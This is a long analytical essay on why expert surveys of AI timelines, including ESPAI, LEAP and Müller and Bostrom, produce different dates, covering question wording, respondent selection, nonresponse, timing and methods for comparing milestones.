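Survey researchers have good evidence that clearer terms change answers. Floyd Fowler showed in 1992 that clarifying ambiguous terms in health questions changed the resulting estimates. Frederick Conrad and Michael Schober later found that telephone respondents understood questions more closely to the way the researchers intended when interviewers could explain them rather than only read them out, though the interviews took longer. Online surveys of AI researchers have no interviewer, so usually no one corrects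 a respondent who misunderstands "every task".

Public forecasts give some reason to doubt that respondents use the definition a survey gives them. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's GovAI report, compares two surveys of Americans. The main one, of 2,000 people, defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". An earlier pilot on an online marketplace for small paid jobs asked about "human-level AI", which it defined as computer systems that can "operate with the intelligence of an average human being". The table shows the median probabilities.

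| Within | High-level machine intelligence (from 2018) | Human-level AI (from 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 54% | 44% |
| 20 years | 70% | 62% |
| 50 years | 88% | 83% |

The main survey's definition seems harder to meet than the pilot's, since it requires beating the median person at nearly everything, yet respondents gave it higher probabilities. If they had paid close attention to the definitions, they would probably have given it lower ones. But the two surveys also had different participants and labels, and either difference could explain a gap of five to ten points. The chapter treats the pilot as evidence that definitions don't explain why the public expects AI sooner than researchers do. It presents the pilot's wording as the 2016 ESPAI definition, but the wording it quotes is much less demanding than ESPAI's "every task".

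A longer definition settles more borderline cases, but it also gives people more reason to skim. One LEAP panelist, for example, misread the question about three scenarios.

### How much of this applies to AI researchers

There are good reasons to expect a label to have less effect in timeline surveys than "welfare" has in spending questions. Spending questions ask what people want, and the choice of words can make the spending sound more or less attractive. Timeline surveys ask for a prediction and nearly always define the milestone, whereas the welfare and climate questions didn't define their terms. In the two AI experiments, changing the label had little or no effect on people's views of what machines can do compared with humans.

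Knowing a subject does not necessarily make experts immune to the effect of a label. In Rasinski's data, wording also affected people with a college education, sometimes more than it affected others. In 1984, changing "law enforcement" to "halting the rising crime rate" raised support for more spending by 22 points among people who had been to college and by three points among those who had only finished high school. Rasinski suggests that educated people may notice distinctions that others miss. AI researchers can draw more distinctions between "AGI", "human-level AI" and "transformative AI" than the public can.

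Firm opinions might protect people from the effect of a label more than education does. Schuldt and colleagues suggest that Democrats may have been unaffected by the climate terms because their views were firmer, although so many of them already believed in climate change that there was little room for an increase. Researchers' opinions about AI dates are evidently not very firm, since ESPAI's two answer formats produce HLMI dates many years apart under the same label and definition. Their answers could well be sensitive to the label too.

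Labels may matter most for respondents who think the milestone has already arrived. People argue publicly about whether existing systems count as "AGI", and someone who has taken a side has an answer before reading the definition. Few people have taken a side on whether existing systems count as "HLMI". If two surveys used the same definition, the one that asked about "AGI" could therefore get more "already here" answers and an earlier median than the one that asked about "HLMI", even if the respondents agreed about what present systems can do.

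It seems plausible that a label could shift a survey's date by a few years in either direction, and a much larger shift can't be ruled out when the definition is short or vague. This is a judgement from indirect evidence, and no experiment provides a number for correcting a survey's date for its label. Comparing the dates from "AGI" surveys with those from "HLMI" surveys wouldn't provide one either, because different surveys define the same label quite differently.

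### An experiment with one definition and several labels

The experiment would be easy to add to an existing survey. Each researcher would see the same definition under "artificial general intelligence", under "high-level machine intelligence", or under no name, with the question referring only to "the systems described above". Everything else would have to stay the same, including the conditions, the answer format and the preceding questions. The invitation shouldn't mention any of the labels, since people with strong feelings about AGI might otherwise be more likely to take part.

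The survey should also vary the definition, to find out how many people rely on the label instead. The 2018 wordings for 90% and 99% of human tasks would suit this, because respondents who saw both put them 25 years apart. If the two definitions produce clearly different dates under "high-level machine intelligence" but nearly the same date under "AGI", people are probably answering the AGI question based on their own idea of the term.

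A third element would test whether explaining the definition more clearly removes the label's effect. Before giving a date, a randomly chosen half of the respondents would decide whether some imaginary systems meet the definition, such as one that does all office work but can't repair a roof, and would then see the correct answers. If the label affects only the half that doesn't do this exercise, clearer explanation is enough to fix the problem. If it affects both halves equally, the word's associations are the more likely cause. Assigning the exercise at random is better than grouping respondents afterwards by how well they understood the definition, because the label may affect how carefully they read it.

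The 2024 ESPAI had 1,580 respondents, which would be enough for the main comparison. With three labels, each group would have about 527 people. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two labels is

35 × √(1/527 + 1/527) ≈ 2.2 points

so the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points. In the 2023 ESPAI, the average probability of HLMI rose by about 1.6 points a year between ten and twenty years ahead. Six points therefore corresponds to a shift of nearly four years over that period, and probably more at later dates, where the curve is likely to be flatter.

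Testing for an interaction, such as whether the label matters less after the exercise, takes far more people. The survey team would have to compare the label's effect with and without the exercise, using groups half the size. That doubles the standard error to 4.3 points, so the team would be likely to detect only a change of about twelve points or more.

The team should also decide in advance which respondents to examine separately. Obvious candidates are people at companies that have announced AGI as their goal and people who have publicly criticised the term, since the word might shift the dates they predict in opposite directions. If the average dates for "AGI" and "high-level machine intelligence" are the same, comparing these groups would help show whether the label has no effect or two effects that cancel out.

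## Differences in who was asked and when

Two surveys can define a milestone in the same words and still produce different dates because they had different respondents or were conducted in different years. The best evidence on how the choice of respondents matters comes from surveys that put one question to several groups. Müller and Bostrom did this with four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh reused their definition of HLMI, which is AI that can carry out most professions at the level of a typical human, for three more groups in January and February 2017.

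| Group | Survey | Responses | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two AGI conferences | Müller and Bostrom | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | Müller and Bostrom | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek AI association | Müller and Bostrom | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI authors | Müller and Bostrom | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
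| AI experts | Walsh | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | Walsh | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | Walsh | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

### One question, several groups

The AGI conferences attracted people who believe that AI research should aim directly at general intelligence, and their 50% year was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. This gap is less reliable than it looks, because the most-cited group had only 29 members and the two groups' mean years were almost identical (2073 and 2072). The groups differed more clearly on what would follow HLMI. The median AGI participant gave superintelligence a 90% chance within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% for the median most-cited author.

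Enthusiasm also affected how many people replied. The response rate was 65% in the AGI group, 29% among the most-cited authors and 10% in the Greek association. The AGI group was only 20% of the people invited but therefore made up 42% of the pooled sample. With equal response rates, the Greek association would have supplied 46% of the answers instead of 15%, and the pooled median would probably have been later than 2040.

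Walsh suspected that this mix of respondents had made the earlier survey's dates too early. His AI experts were people who had published at two large AI conferences, and his robotics experts had published at a robotics conference or were fellows of a professional society. His non-experts were readers of a news article about an AI that had beaten top poker players.

The non-experts' 50% year was 22 years earlier than the AI experts' and 26 years earlier than the robotics experts'. All three groups answered the same question within about two weeks, so neither the definition nor the date can explain the gap. The gap is as large as the spread among the five headline years from Müller and Bostrom to LEAP. But it doesn't measure the effect of expertise alone, because the non-experts had just read about a striking AI success and had chosen to click a link to the survey.

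The four-year difference between the two expert groups' medians means very little. Walsh offered a short list of years, with none between 2050 and 2075, and estimated both medians by interpolating between those two years. He found no significant difference between the groups.

Walsh's AI experts gave a date of 2061, 21 years later than the 2040 given by Müller and Bostrom's pooled respondents, even though Walsh had thought that recent advances in deep learning might bring the date forward. The change of respondents is a better explanation for much of the gap than a loss of confidence in AI, but eleven years remain if we compare Walsh's AI experts with the most-cited authors alone. His respondents had also just classified 70 occupations by whether they were at risk of automation, which may have reminded them of jobs that are hard to automate.

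Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey was meant to test whether leading researchers were more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's sample, but it can't show that they were, because it also changed the question. Of the 193 fellows he contacted, 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never". But superintelligence is a harder milestone than HLMI, and a fellow who chose "more than 25 years" could have had 2042 or 2200 in mind. Walsh notes that the answers look similar to the earlier ones if they are read as the years by which respondents saw a 90% chance of reaching the milestone.

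### AI safety leaders and conference authors

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk gave their timelines before a summit for people in those fields. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. In December 2024, ESPAI's respondents, who publish at general AI venues, had given 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

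The summit survey defined AGI as AI that can perform more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than human workers. This resembles FAOL, except that AI need not be able to perform the remaining roles.

How much of the gap comes from the respondents depends on which ESPAI question we use. In the 2018 survey of conference attendees, lowering the threshold from 99% of tasks to 90% halved the predicted wait. Halving the 18-year wait for HLMI gives nine years from the end of 2024, or about 2033, so the easier definition could account for the whole difference. For FAOL, the easier definition would have to shorten a 74-year wait to about nine years. That is roughly an eightfold reduction, more than any pair of thresholds in the 2018 survey produced. Both calculations are rough because the 2018 ratio comes from different respondents and questions.

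Who responded probably still affected the results. People who think AGI is a century away have less reason to make AI safety their career, the organisers chose whom to invite, and the published results include only those who agreed to share their answers. A group selected partly for similar beliefs would tend to agree whether or not those beliefs were accurate, so the narrow range of dates is weak evidence that 2033 is right.

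Some respondents said that manual work had pushed their dates later, and one estimated the effect at one to three years. If that estimate is typical, this group would give a similar date for a milestone limited to computer work.

### The same researchers three years apart

Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues avoided changing respondents by going back to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier forecast. These people saw the 2016 HLMI question again, with the same definition, instruction about disruption and answer format. The group's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076.

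This shift can't come from a new wording or a different set of people. But it isn't statistically significant, which the paper suggests is likely due to the small sample. A larger sample might have confirmed the shift or shown that there wasn't one. People can also give different answers on two occasions without having changed their minds, especially about something decades away. The researchers didn't repeat the questions after a few weeks to measure this variation.

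Each of the two years comes from a curve for the whole group, built from the medians of the individual curves' two parameters, so the 14-year difference also doesn't show that a typical person moved their date by 14 years. Some of the 49 people may have moved their dates much later while others moved theirs earlier, and the group's year would not reflect this.

The returning respondents were only 14% of the original sample, although they seem to have been fairly typical of it in 2016. The same method gives a 50% year of 2058 for the whole 2016 sample, four years earlier than theirs. This comparison doesn't show whether the people who did not return would have changed their forecasts in the same direction.

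The researchers also surveyed a new group, authors at two 2018 machine-learning conferences, whose 50% year was 2060. They took the small difference from 2058 as a sign that opinion had stayed stable. However, the new group was asked about an easier milestone, more than 90% of economically relevant tasks with no cost limit. If opinion had stayed the same, the easier milestone should have produced an earlier date. Opinion may therefore have moved later by more than two years, and the 49 returning respondents also moved towards later dates.

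The 16-year gap between the new group's 2060 and the returning group's 2076 is just as hard to interpret. The groups differ in both their members and the milestones they were asked about, and the paper mentions the instruction about disruption only for the returning group. Timing also varied somewhat within the new group. Most answered in September and October 2019, but a technical error had removed questions from some questionnaires, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020.

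### People who don't answer

ESPAI's response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to about 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, but the last two figures seem to use different denominators. AI Impacts calculated the 2023 rate from the 18,459 addresses that worked, excluding 1,607 failed emails. The 2024 rate in Portfolio is a share of all invited addresses. If the failed emails were included, the 2023 rate would be 14%, so participation fell slightly less than the published rates suggest.

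A low rate doesn't bias a survey unless the people who answer differ from those who don't. If r is the response rate, the average over everyone invited is

average = r × (respondents' average) + (1 − r) × (non-respondents' average)

In 2023, respondents put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at about 35% on average. If non-respondents would have averaged 25%, the average for everyone would be 26.5%. If they would also have averaged 35%, including them would not change the result. The non-respondents' average is unknown, so the argument is about how much it could differ from the respondents' average.

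Commenting on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a user called lilly argued that a 15% response rate was too low to support conclusions about AI researchers in general. She pointed out that leading medical journals ask for more than 60%, and suspected that respondents were more likely to be young, to work in universities and to know the earlier surveys. She suggested offering more money to a smaller random sample. Katja Grace replied that her team had already tried offering $100, and that if anything this lowered the response rate.

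The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to estimate the size of the bias. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to respond, the true share would be about 20%. He considered a threefold difference implausibly large, because the biggest gaps between demographic groups, such as academia and industry, were about 1.5-fold.

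In its FAQ, AI Impacts defends the survey's response rate by comparing it with those of other surveys. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a rate of 4%. These comparisons show that ESPAI's response rate is fairly good for a survey of its kind, but they don't show that its respondents are representative.

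Its other evidence is more relevant. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because they disliked the later questions. About 15% of those who looked at the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages. In 2022, the team varied the logos on the invitation, one of which belonged to an institute known for its concern about AI risk, and found similar response rates. People who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

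Most of this evidence concerns the survey's risk estimates, though, and it is less reassuring about dates. The vague invitation doesn't mention risk, but it does mention that the survey is about AI progress, which is the topic of the HLMI question. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a fantasy might therefore ignore the email. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire because he thought even asking such questions was "a waste of time".

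If researchers whose dates fell in the earlier half of ESPAI's forecasts were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up 40% of the researchers invited rather than half. The median date among everyone invited would then be at the 58th percentile of the dates in the survey. The difference in years would depend on how spread out the dates are just after the survey's median.

The measured differences in participation suggest a bias in the opposite direction, toward later dates. According to AI Impacts, people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make the survey's date slightly earlier. Women were 66% as likely to respond, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

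Few survey teams have tried to find out what non-respondents think. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and pressed them by email, but only three replied. The two from the group of most-cited authors gave early dates, averaging 2025 for a 50% chance of HLMI. The one from the philosophy conference gave a date 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect HLMI later, but three conflicting answers are weak evidence.

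### People outside the pool

Portfolio reports that the 2024 ESPAI probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies. The response rate can't reveal this shortage because it describes only the people who were invited. Researchers who don't publish at the survey's six venues never get an invitation, so higher payments and more reminders wouldn't help.

Low participation may add to the shortage of respondents from outside academia. Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues found that their respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in academia, but saw no worrying level of bias overall.

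Including more company researchers would probably make ESPAI's date earlier, since they see unreleased systems and have chosen to work on building more capable ones. But this is a guess, and the effect on an average might be small. If company researchers were a tenth of all researchers and put the chance of HLMI by some year 30 percentage points higher than everyone else did, adding them would raise the average by three points. The shortage of company researchers matters more to readers who want to know what the people closest to the newest systems think.

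Selection also occurs before any survey begins. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. People who believe that AI has a great future are more likely to become AI researchers, so even if every researcher answered a survey, their dates could be earlier than those of equally well-informed outsiders.

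### December 2024 and spring 2026

ESPAI's respondents answered in December 2024, about sixteen months before LEAP's panelists. ESPAI's forecast of 2042 is therefore the older opinion, even though it was published three months after LEAP's forecast of 2050.

Forecasts can change substantially in sixteen months. ESPAI's HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 waves, which AI Impacts described as eventful, and another five years earlier over a similar interval before the 2024 wave. If it had moved another five to 13 years earlier by spring 2026, ESPAI's respondents would have given a year between 2029 and 2037. This range is an illustration, not an estimate, because opinion might have stayed the same or reversed.

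The delay also makes the disagreement with LEAP harder to explain. LEAP's 50% year for AGI, 2050, is eight years later than ESPAI's for HLMI. If AI researchers in general moved towards earlier dates during those sixteen months, the gap would have been wider had the two surveys been taken at the same time. The delay could explain LEAP's later date only if researchers had come to expect slower progress.

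Even the AI safety leaders' answers from February 2026 may already be out of date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a sharp change of tone within a few weeks that autumn. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, said that an intelligence explosion seemed likely in 2027 "after all". The most influential new evidence was a report METR released on 5 November. It concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, measured by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic had redacted the most important data, so outsiders couldn't check the conclusion.

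The article quotes some of the most alarmed people in the field, who aren't representative even of AI safety researchers, so we can't use it to estimate how far the February median of 2033 would have moved. It does give good reason to record the month of a forecast as well as the year.

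## Methods for comparing surveys with different milestones

When two surveys give different 50% years, they usually differ in their respondents, month, answer format and conditions as well as in their definition of the milestone. The methods below are ordered from those that hold most of these factors constant to those that hold none. The better methods need a new survey, so people who have only published results usually have to rely on the weaker ones.

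### Repeating the same question

A survey team can measure how opinion about a milestone has changed by asking the same kind of people the same question again, without converting between milestones. Grace kept the 2022 ESPAI as close to the 2016 one as practical for this reason. Between those two surveys, Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues reworded many of the 2016 questions, including the definition of HLMI. According to AI Impacts, this limits how far their results can be compared with the rest of the series.

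Repetition also makes it easier to check other explanations for a change in forecasts. ESPAI's HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in the wave when the team tripled the number of venues, so the new venues might have caused the shift. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, which makes this unlikely. Among people who answered in years, a shift this large would also be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001), according to a test that excludes the most extreme answers.

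Repeating a question shows how forecasts have changed for that milestone only. ESPAI asked about 32 narrower tasks in identical words in 2022 and 2023. Dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year, compared with 13 years for HLMI. Of the 18 tasks for which the paper compares 2016 with the later waves, the dates for 15 had moved later. Someone who followed only the HLMI question would conclude that researchers had become much more optimistic about AI, but the task forecasts since 2016 suggest the opposite.

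Comparing answers to the same question across survey waves doesn't work if the question's meaning has changed. The ESPAI team kept all the 2016 tasks in later waves, whether or not it thought AI had already achieved them. Once AI can arguably do a task, a respondent's date depends partly on how strictly they read the description. Forecasts of HLMI will have the same problem if many researchers come to think it has arrived.

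Asking the same people each time is better still. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10 for something as momentous as the rise of humans. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Two separate samples could have shown a change in the average, but not that 15% of the 264 moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

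When surveys repeat their questions, analysts can also make a limited comparison between different milestones by looking at the direction of change, without converting any dates. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues in this way that forecasts have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, whatever definition they use. This is reasonable for the direction of change but can't be extended to its size. In one repeated survey, the date for HLMI moved 13 years between 2022 and 2023, while the date for FAOL moved 48. Even the direction can differ. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved slightly earlier while the FAOL date moved more than 25 years later.

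### Giving both definitions to one sample

If two surveys have already used different definitions, a new survey can find the conversion between them. The team takes one group of respondents and randomly assigns half of them definition A and the other half definition B, with everything else the same. It then has two aggregate curves, F_A and F_B. A year t for milestone A corresponds to the year u at which the other curve reaches the same probability:

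F_B(u) = F_A(t)

Educational testers use essentially the same procedure to convert scores between two versions of an exam.

ESPAI randomly assigned respondents to questions about either HLMI or FAOL, so their answers can illustrate a conversion between milestones, although the questions differ in more than their definitions. The dates below are for the 2023 survey and come from Adamczewski's run of the original method.

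| Probability | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | Ratio of waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 63 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 | 9.4 |

No single number of years converts a forecast for one milestone into a forecast for the other. The ratio of waiting times is nearly constant for the first two rows, which fits the earlier evidence that ratios carry over better than differences. The last row is mostly extrapolation, which makes it too unreliable to use.

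A conversion can be fairly precise for nearer dates. If the 2024 ESPAI's respondents are split into two groups of 790, the difference between the groups' averages has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, or roughly two years, under the assumptions behind the label experiment.

The design of the experiment depends on its aim. If the aim is to translate one survey's published year into another's, each half of the sample should get one survey's full question as originally asked, including the conditions, the preceding questions and the answer format. If the aim is to learn how much the definition matters, the two halves' questions should differ only in the definition.

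The main weakness is that a conversion measured on one group may not hold for another, or for the same group two years later. Some questions are also hard to put to a different group. LEAP panelists, for example, forecast when most of their panel will agree that AGI exists, and a conference author who has never heard of the panel has little basis for an answer.

Teams that can't run both versions can instead add one identical question to two surveys with different milestones, ideally one about something that will happen soon. LEAP already has a suitable question on when AI will be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. If ESPAI's respondents answered the same question, any difference from LEAP's 2030 would come from the respondents or the month of the survey, not the definition.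 This wouldn't give an exact correction, because a group can be optimistic about software and pessimistic about everything else.

### Anchoring vignettes

Randomising definitions doesn't help when respondents read the same definition differently. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes for that problem in 2004. In their best-known example, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs, even though Mexican voters had recently removed a ruling party. The researchers also asked respondents to rate how much say imaginary citizens in short stories had. When they compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the imaginary citizens, the order of the two countries reversed, because Chinese respondents had been using a lower standard for what counts as having a say.

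In a timeline survey, the stories would describe AI systems. Respondents would read about, say, three of them:

1. A system that does most office jobs as well as a typical employee, at three times the cost.
2. A system that does every office job better than nine in ten professionals, at the same cost.
3. A system that does all this and manual work as well.

Each respondent would say which of the three systems count as AGI, then give a date for AGI and for each system. Suppose one person counts all three as AGI and gives 2030 as the date for AGI, while another counts only the third and gives 2042. If both expect the first system in 2030 and the third in 2042, their AGI dates differ by twelve years only because they define AGI differently.

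Asking respondents whether described systems meet a milestone would be most useful for surveys with loose definitions. In the Cybernews poll, for example, Playtech.ro reports that 26.2% of researchers thought AI that improves itself already exists, more than the 22.3% who thought AGI does. The survey described self-improvement as a system contributing to a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human involvement. Some respondents may have counted any AI that helps write its successor's code, while others may have counted only a system that does nearly all the work. Asking about a few described systems would show how many people held each view.

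The method assumes that respondents apply the same standard when they date AGI as when they judge the described systems, and that they all picture the same systems when they read the descriptions. The second assumption is doubtful, since people read LEAP's "slow" scenario in very different ways. AI systems are also harder to rank than degrees of political influence. A very capable but expensive system and a cheap but mediocre one don't fall on a single scale, so the descriptions would have to differ in one respect at a time.

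None of the timeline surveys discussed here used vignettes, so it isn't known how well they would work. Vignettes also correct only for differences in how people interpret the milestone, not for differences in conditions, answer format or aggregation.

### Bounds from entailment

When one milestone entails another, a survey's date for the harder milestone is the latest date its respondents could coherently give for the easier one. This method requires only the two definitions and one survey. In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, so if they were coherent, they would have given at least a 10% chance by 2027 to anything HLMI entails.

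Bounds are more useful in pairs. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher's team, the median respondent gave 2043 for AI that can do 90% of tasks and 2068 for 99%. Respondents gave no date for 95%, but a coherent one must fall between those years. The range is 25 years wide, but it requires no assumption about how dates vary between the two thresholds.

The method fails if the entailment has exceptions, and many of the surveys' definitions leave room for them. A more serious problem is that respondents' answers don't follow the entailment. In the 2024 ESPAI, one random group's date for FAOL was 56 years later than the other group's date for HLMI, although HLMI at least comes close to entailing FAOL. An entailment bound therefore holds for a consistent person's answers but can be off by decades for those of a group of researchers.

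### Regressing dates on the parts of a definition

With enough surveys, analysts could code each definition by its attributes and estimate the effect of each one. The coding might record whether the milestone covers nearly all work, whether it includes manual work and whether machines have to be cheaper than people. If w is the wait until a survey's 50% year, the model would be

log w = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + error

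where each x is 1 if the definition has an attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithm makes each attribute multiply the wait by a constant factor. If b₁ were 0.7, for instance, the first attribute would double it.

There are far too few surveys to fit a regression of the dates on the attributes of each definition. The results table in AI Impacts' list of surveys has 13 rows with a 50% year. Four of them are the groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and three are waves of ESPAI. Walsh reused Müller and Bostrom's wording, so the 13 rows contain only seven distinct definitions. A regression on the six attributes set out earlier (share of work, human comparator, cost, physical work, number of systems, and what has to happen) would need at least seven coefficients, including the constant. Seven coefficients can generally fit seven definitions perfectly, whatever the dates are, so the fit would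 be meaningless. The regression would also need coefficients for the answer format, the conditions, the respondents, the statistic and the year.

Some surveys also differ from the others in several attributes at once. Among the definitions in that list, only ESPAI's requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, so a regression can't separate the effect of cost from the effects of everything else peculiar to ESPAI. Adding LEAP wouldn't help much, because it is the only survey here that uses the 90th-percentile professional, explicitly excludes physical work and requires the system to be on sale. The regression would have to estimate three effects from one date.

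Applying the regression across the existing surveys would produce numbers that look precise but mean very little. Analysts could keep part of the method by using only contrasts within surveys. The 2018 survey gives a factor of 2 for moving from 90% of tasks to 99%, and of 1.3 for requiring a single system at the 90% level, both from answers by the same respondents. A survey team could estimate the other effects by randomising the attributes. Six attributes with two versions each make 64 definitions, and if each of 1,580 people gave a date for one definition, about 790 people would see each version of every attribute. The regression would then analyse experimental data, which would make its results much more trustworthy.

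### Treating different milestones as the same

The easiest method is to assume that the milestones are similar enough to compare their dates directly. AI Impacts does this in its list of surveys, where the years for a 50% chance of human-level AI range from 2035 to 2074 "if we collapse a few slightly different meanings" of the term. The table shows what the merged figures refer to.

| Survey | What the 50% year is for | Year as listed |
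|---|---|---|
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | AI that passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, four groups | AI that can do most professions | 2040 to 2050 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | "Human-level machine intelligence", with no further definition | 2050 |
| ESPAI, three waves | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 to 2061 |
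| Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019 | Machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2059 |
| Walsh's AI experts, 2017 | AI that can do most professions | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher's team, 2018 | One system that does 99% of paid tasks | 2074 |

The two ends of the range belong to milestones that few people would consider equivalent. Kruel's milestone doesn't require the AI to drive, cook or persuade, and AI Impacts writes that people might expect it to be reached before fully human-level AI. The 2074 date is for a single system that can do practically everything people do for money.

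The merged range also depends on AI Impacts' choice to use the HLMI date for each ESPAI wave and omit FAOL. If its table had included the FAOL dates, the range would have run from 2035 to 2164. FAOL is closer in meaning to HLMI than Kruel's milestone is, so the definitions alone don't justify including Kruel's milestone and omitting FAOL.

Merging surveys with different milestones can create an apparent trend. AI Impacts' summary reports that estimates of the 10% year were all in the 2020s before 2016 and in the 2030s afterwards, with one exception in 2046. The later dates may reflect different milestones rather than growing pessimism, because the later group includes the 2018 and 2019 surveys, which set thresholds of 99% and 90% of tasks, while some of the earlier surveys covered only the Turing test or a few intellectual fields. The summary also no longer matches the table on the same page,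 which lists 2029 and 2027 for the two most recent ESPAI waves.

Differences in definition don't explain the whole spread. Expert groups that answered the same Müller and Bostrom question gave years from 2040 to 2065 for a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. AI Impacts prints the exact wordings below its table, so a careful reader can separate the milestones the table combines, but an article that quotes only the range doesn't allow this.

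Walsh notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey on superintelligence seems to agree with Müller and Bostrom's if we treat its question as equivalent to theirs about the year by which there is a 90% chance of HLMI. The pooled 90% year in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2075, which fits the most popular answer in Etzioni's, "more than 25 years".

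But the match depends on the choice of 90%. The pooled 50% year was 2040, 24 years after Etzioni's survey, which falls just inside his "10 to 25 years" band. Only 7.5% of his respondents chose that band. An analyst who used the 50% year for HLMI as the date for superintelligence would have found a mismatch between the surveys.

Neither questionnaire gives a reason to prefer one pairing over the other. If Etzioni's respondents gave the year in which they thought superintelligence became more likely than not, equating that year with the year HLMI reaches a 90% chance assumes that superintelligence comes about 35 years after HLMI (2075 minus 2040). The assumption has some support, since the median respondent among the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave superintelligence a 50% chance within 30 years of HLMI, but Etzioni's answers are too coarse to confirm it. Walsh warns that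 it is "very difficult to draw many conclusions" from the comparison, and he solved the problem by putting Müller and Bostrom's question to new groups.

Adamczewski's pooling of HLMI and FAOL is less problematic, because the same survey team asked both questions at the same time, of randomly assigned groups. Readers can at least see how far apart the answers were before he combined them.

### ESPAI's 2042 and LEAP's 2050

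ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI and LEAP's 2050 for AGI, the two most recent expert dates in the earlier table of headline years, are a good test of these methods.

No one has repeated either survey's question in the other or randomly assigned respondents to the two definitions, so the best remaining method is to check whether reaching one milestone entails reaching the other. An AI that can do every task better and more cheaply seems also able to do most non-physical tasks better at a higher price, which is LEAP's milestone. LEAP's date should therefore be the earlier one, but it is eight years later. The table lists what could have reversed the order.

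| What differs | Likely effect on the gap once corrected | Can published data correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP assumes that agreement comes before 2100 | Wider | Yes, roughly |
| LEAP reports the middle respondent, ESPAI a combined curve from two answer formats | Wider | Partly, from the 2023 answers |
| ESPAI answered 16 months earlier | Probably wider | No |
| ESPAI assumes no major disruption to science | Narrower | No |
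| LEAP's panel has to agree that AGI exists | Narrower | No |
| LEAP's system has to be on sale | Narrower | No |
| Respondents | Unknown | Partly |
| LEAP's definition refers to occupations | Probably narrower | No |

The first correction uses the arithmetic for conditional forecasts to remove the assumption that the panel agrees before 2100. This moves LEAP's 50% year to about 2057 or 2058 and widens the gap to 15 or 16 years.

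The second correction changes ESPAI's year. LEAP's panelists apparently gave years for stated probabilities, and the Institute reports the median expert's answer. The closest match in ESPAI is the median answer among respondents who also gave years, which in 2023 was 20 years, compared with 24 for the published aggregate. If the same proportion held in 2024, the published wait of 18 years would become 15, giving a date of 2039. LEAP's unconditional date is 18 or 19 years later.

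The corrections that published data allow make the puzzle worse. The surveys' different dates don't help explain it either. LEAP's experts raised their estimates of AI's effect on society between summer 2025 and spring 2026, so they hadn't become more sceptical in the months before they gave 2050.

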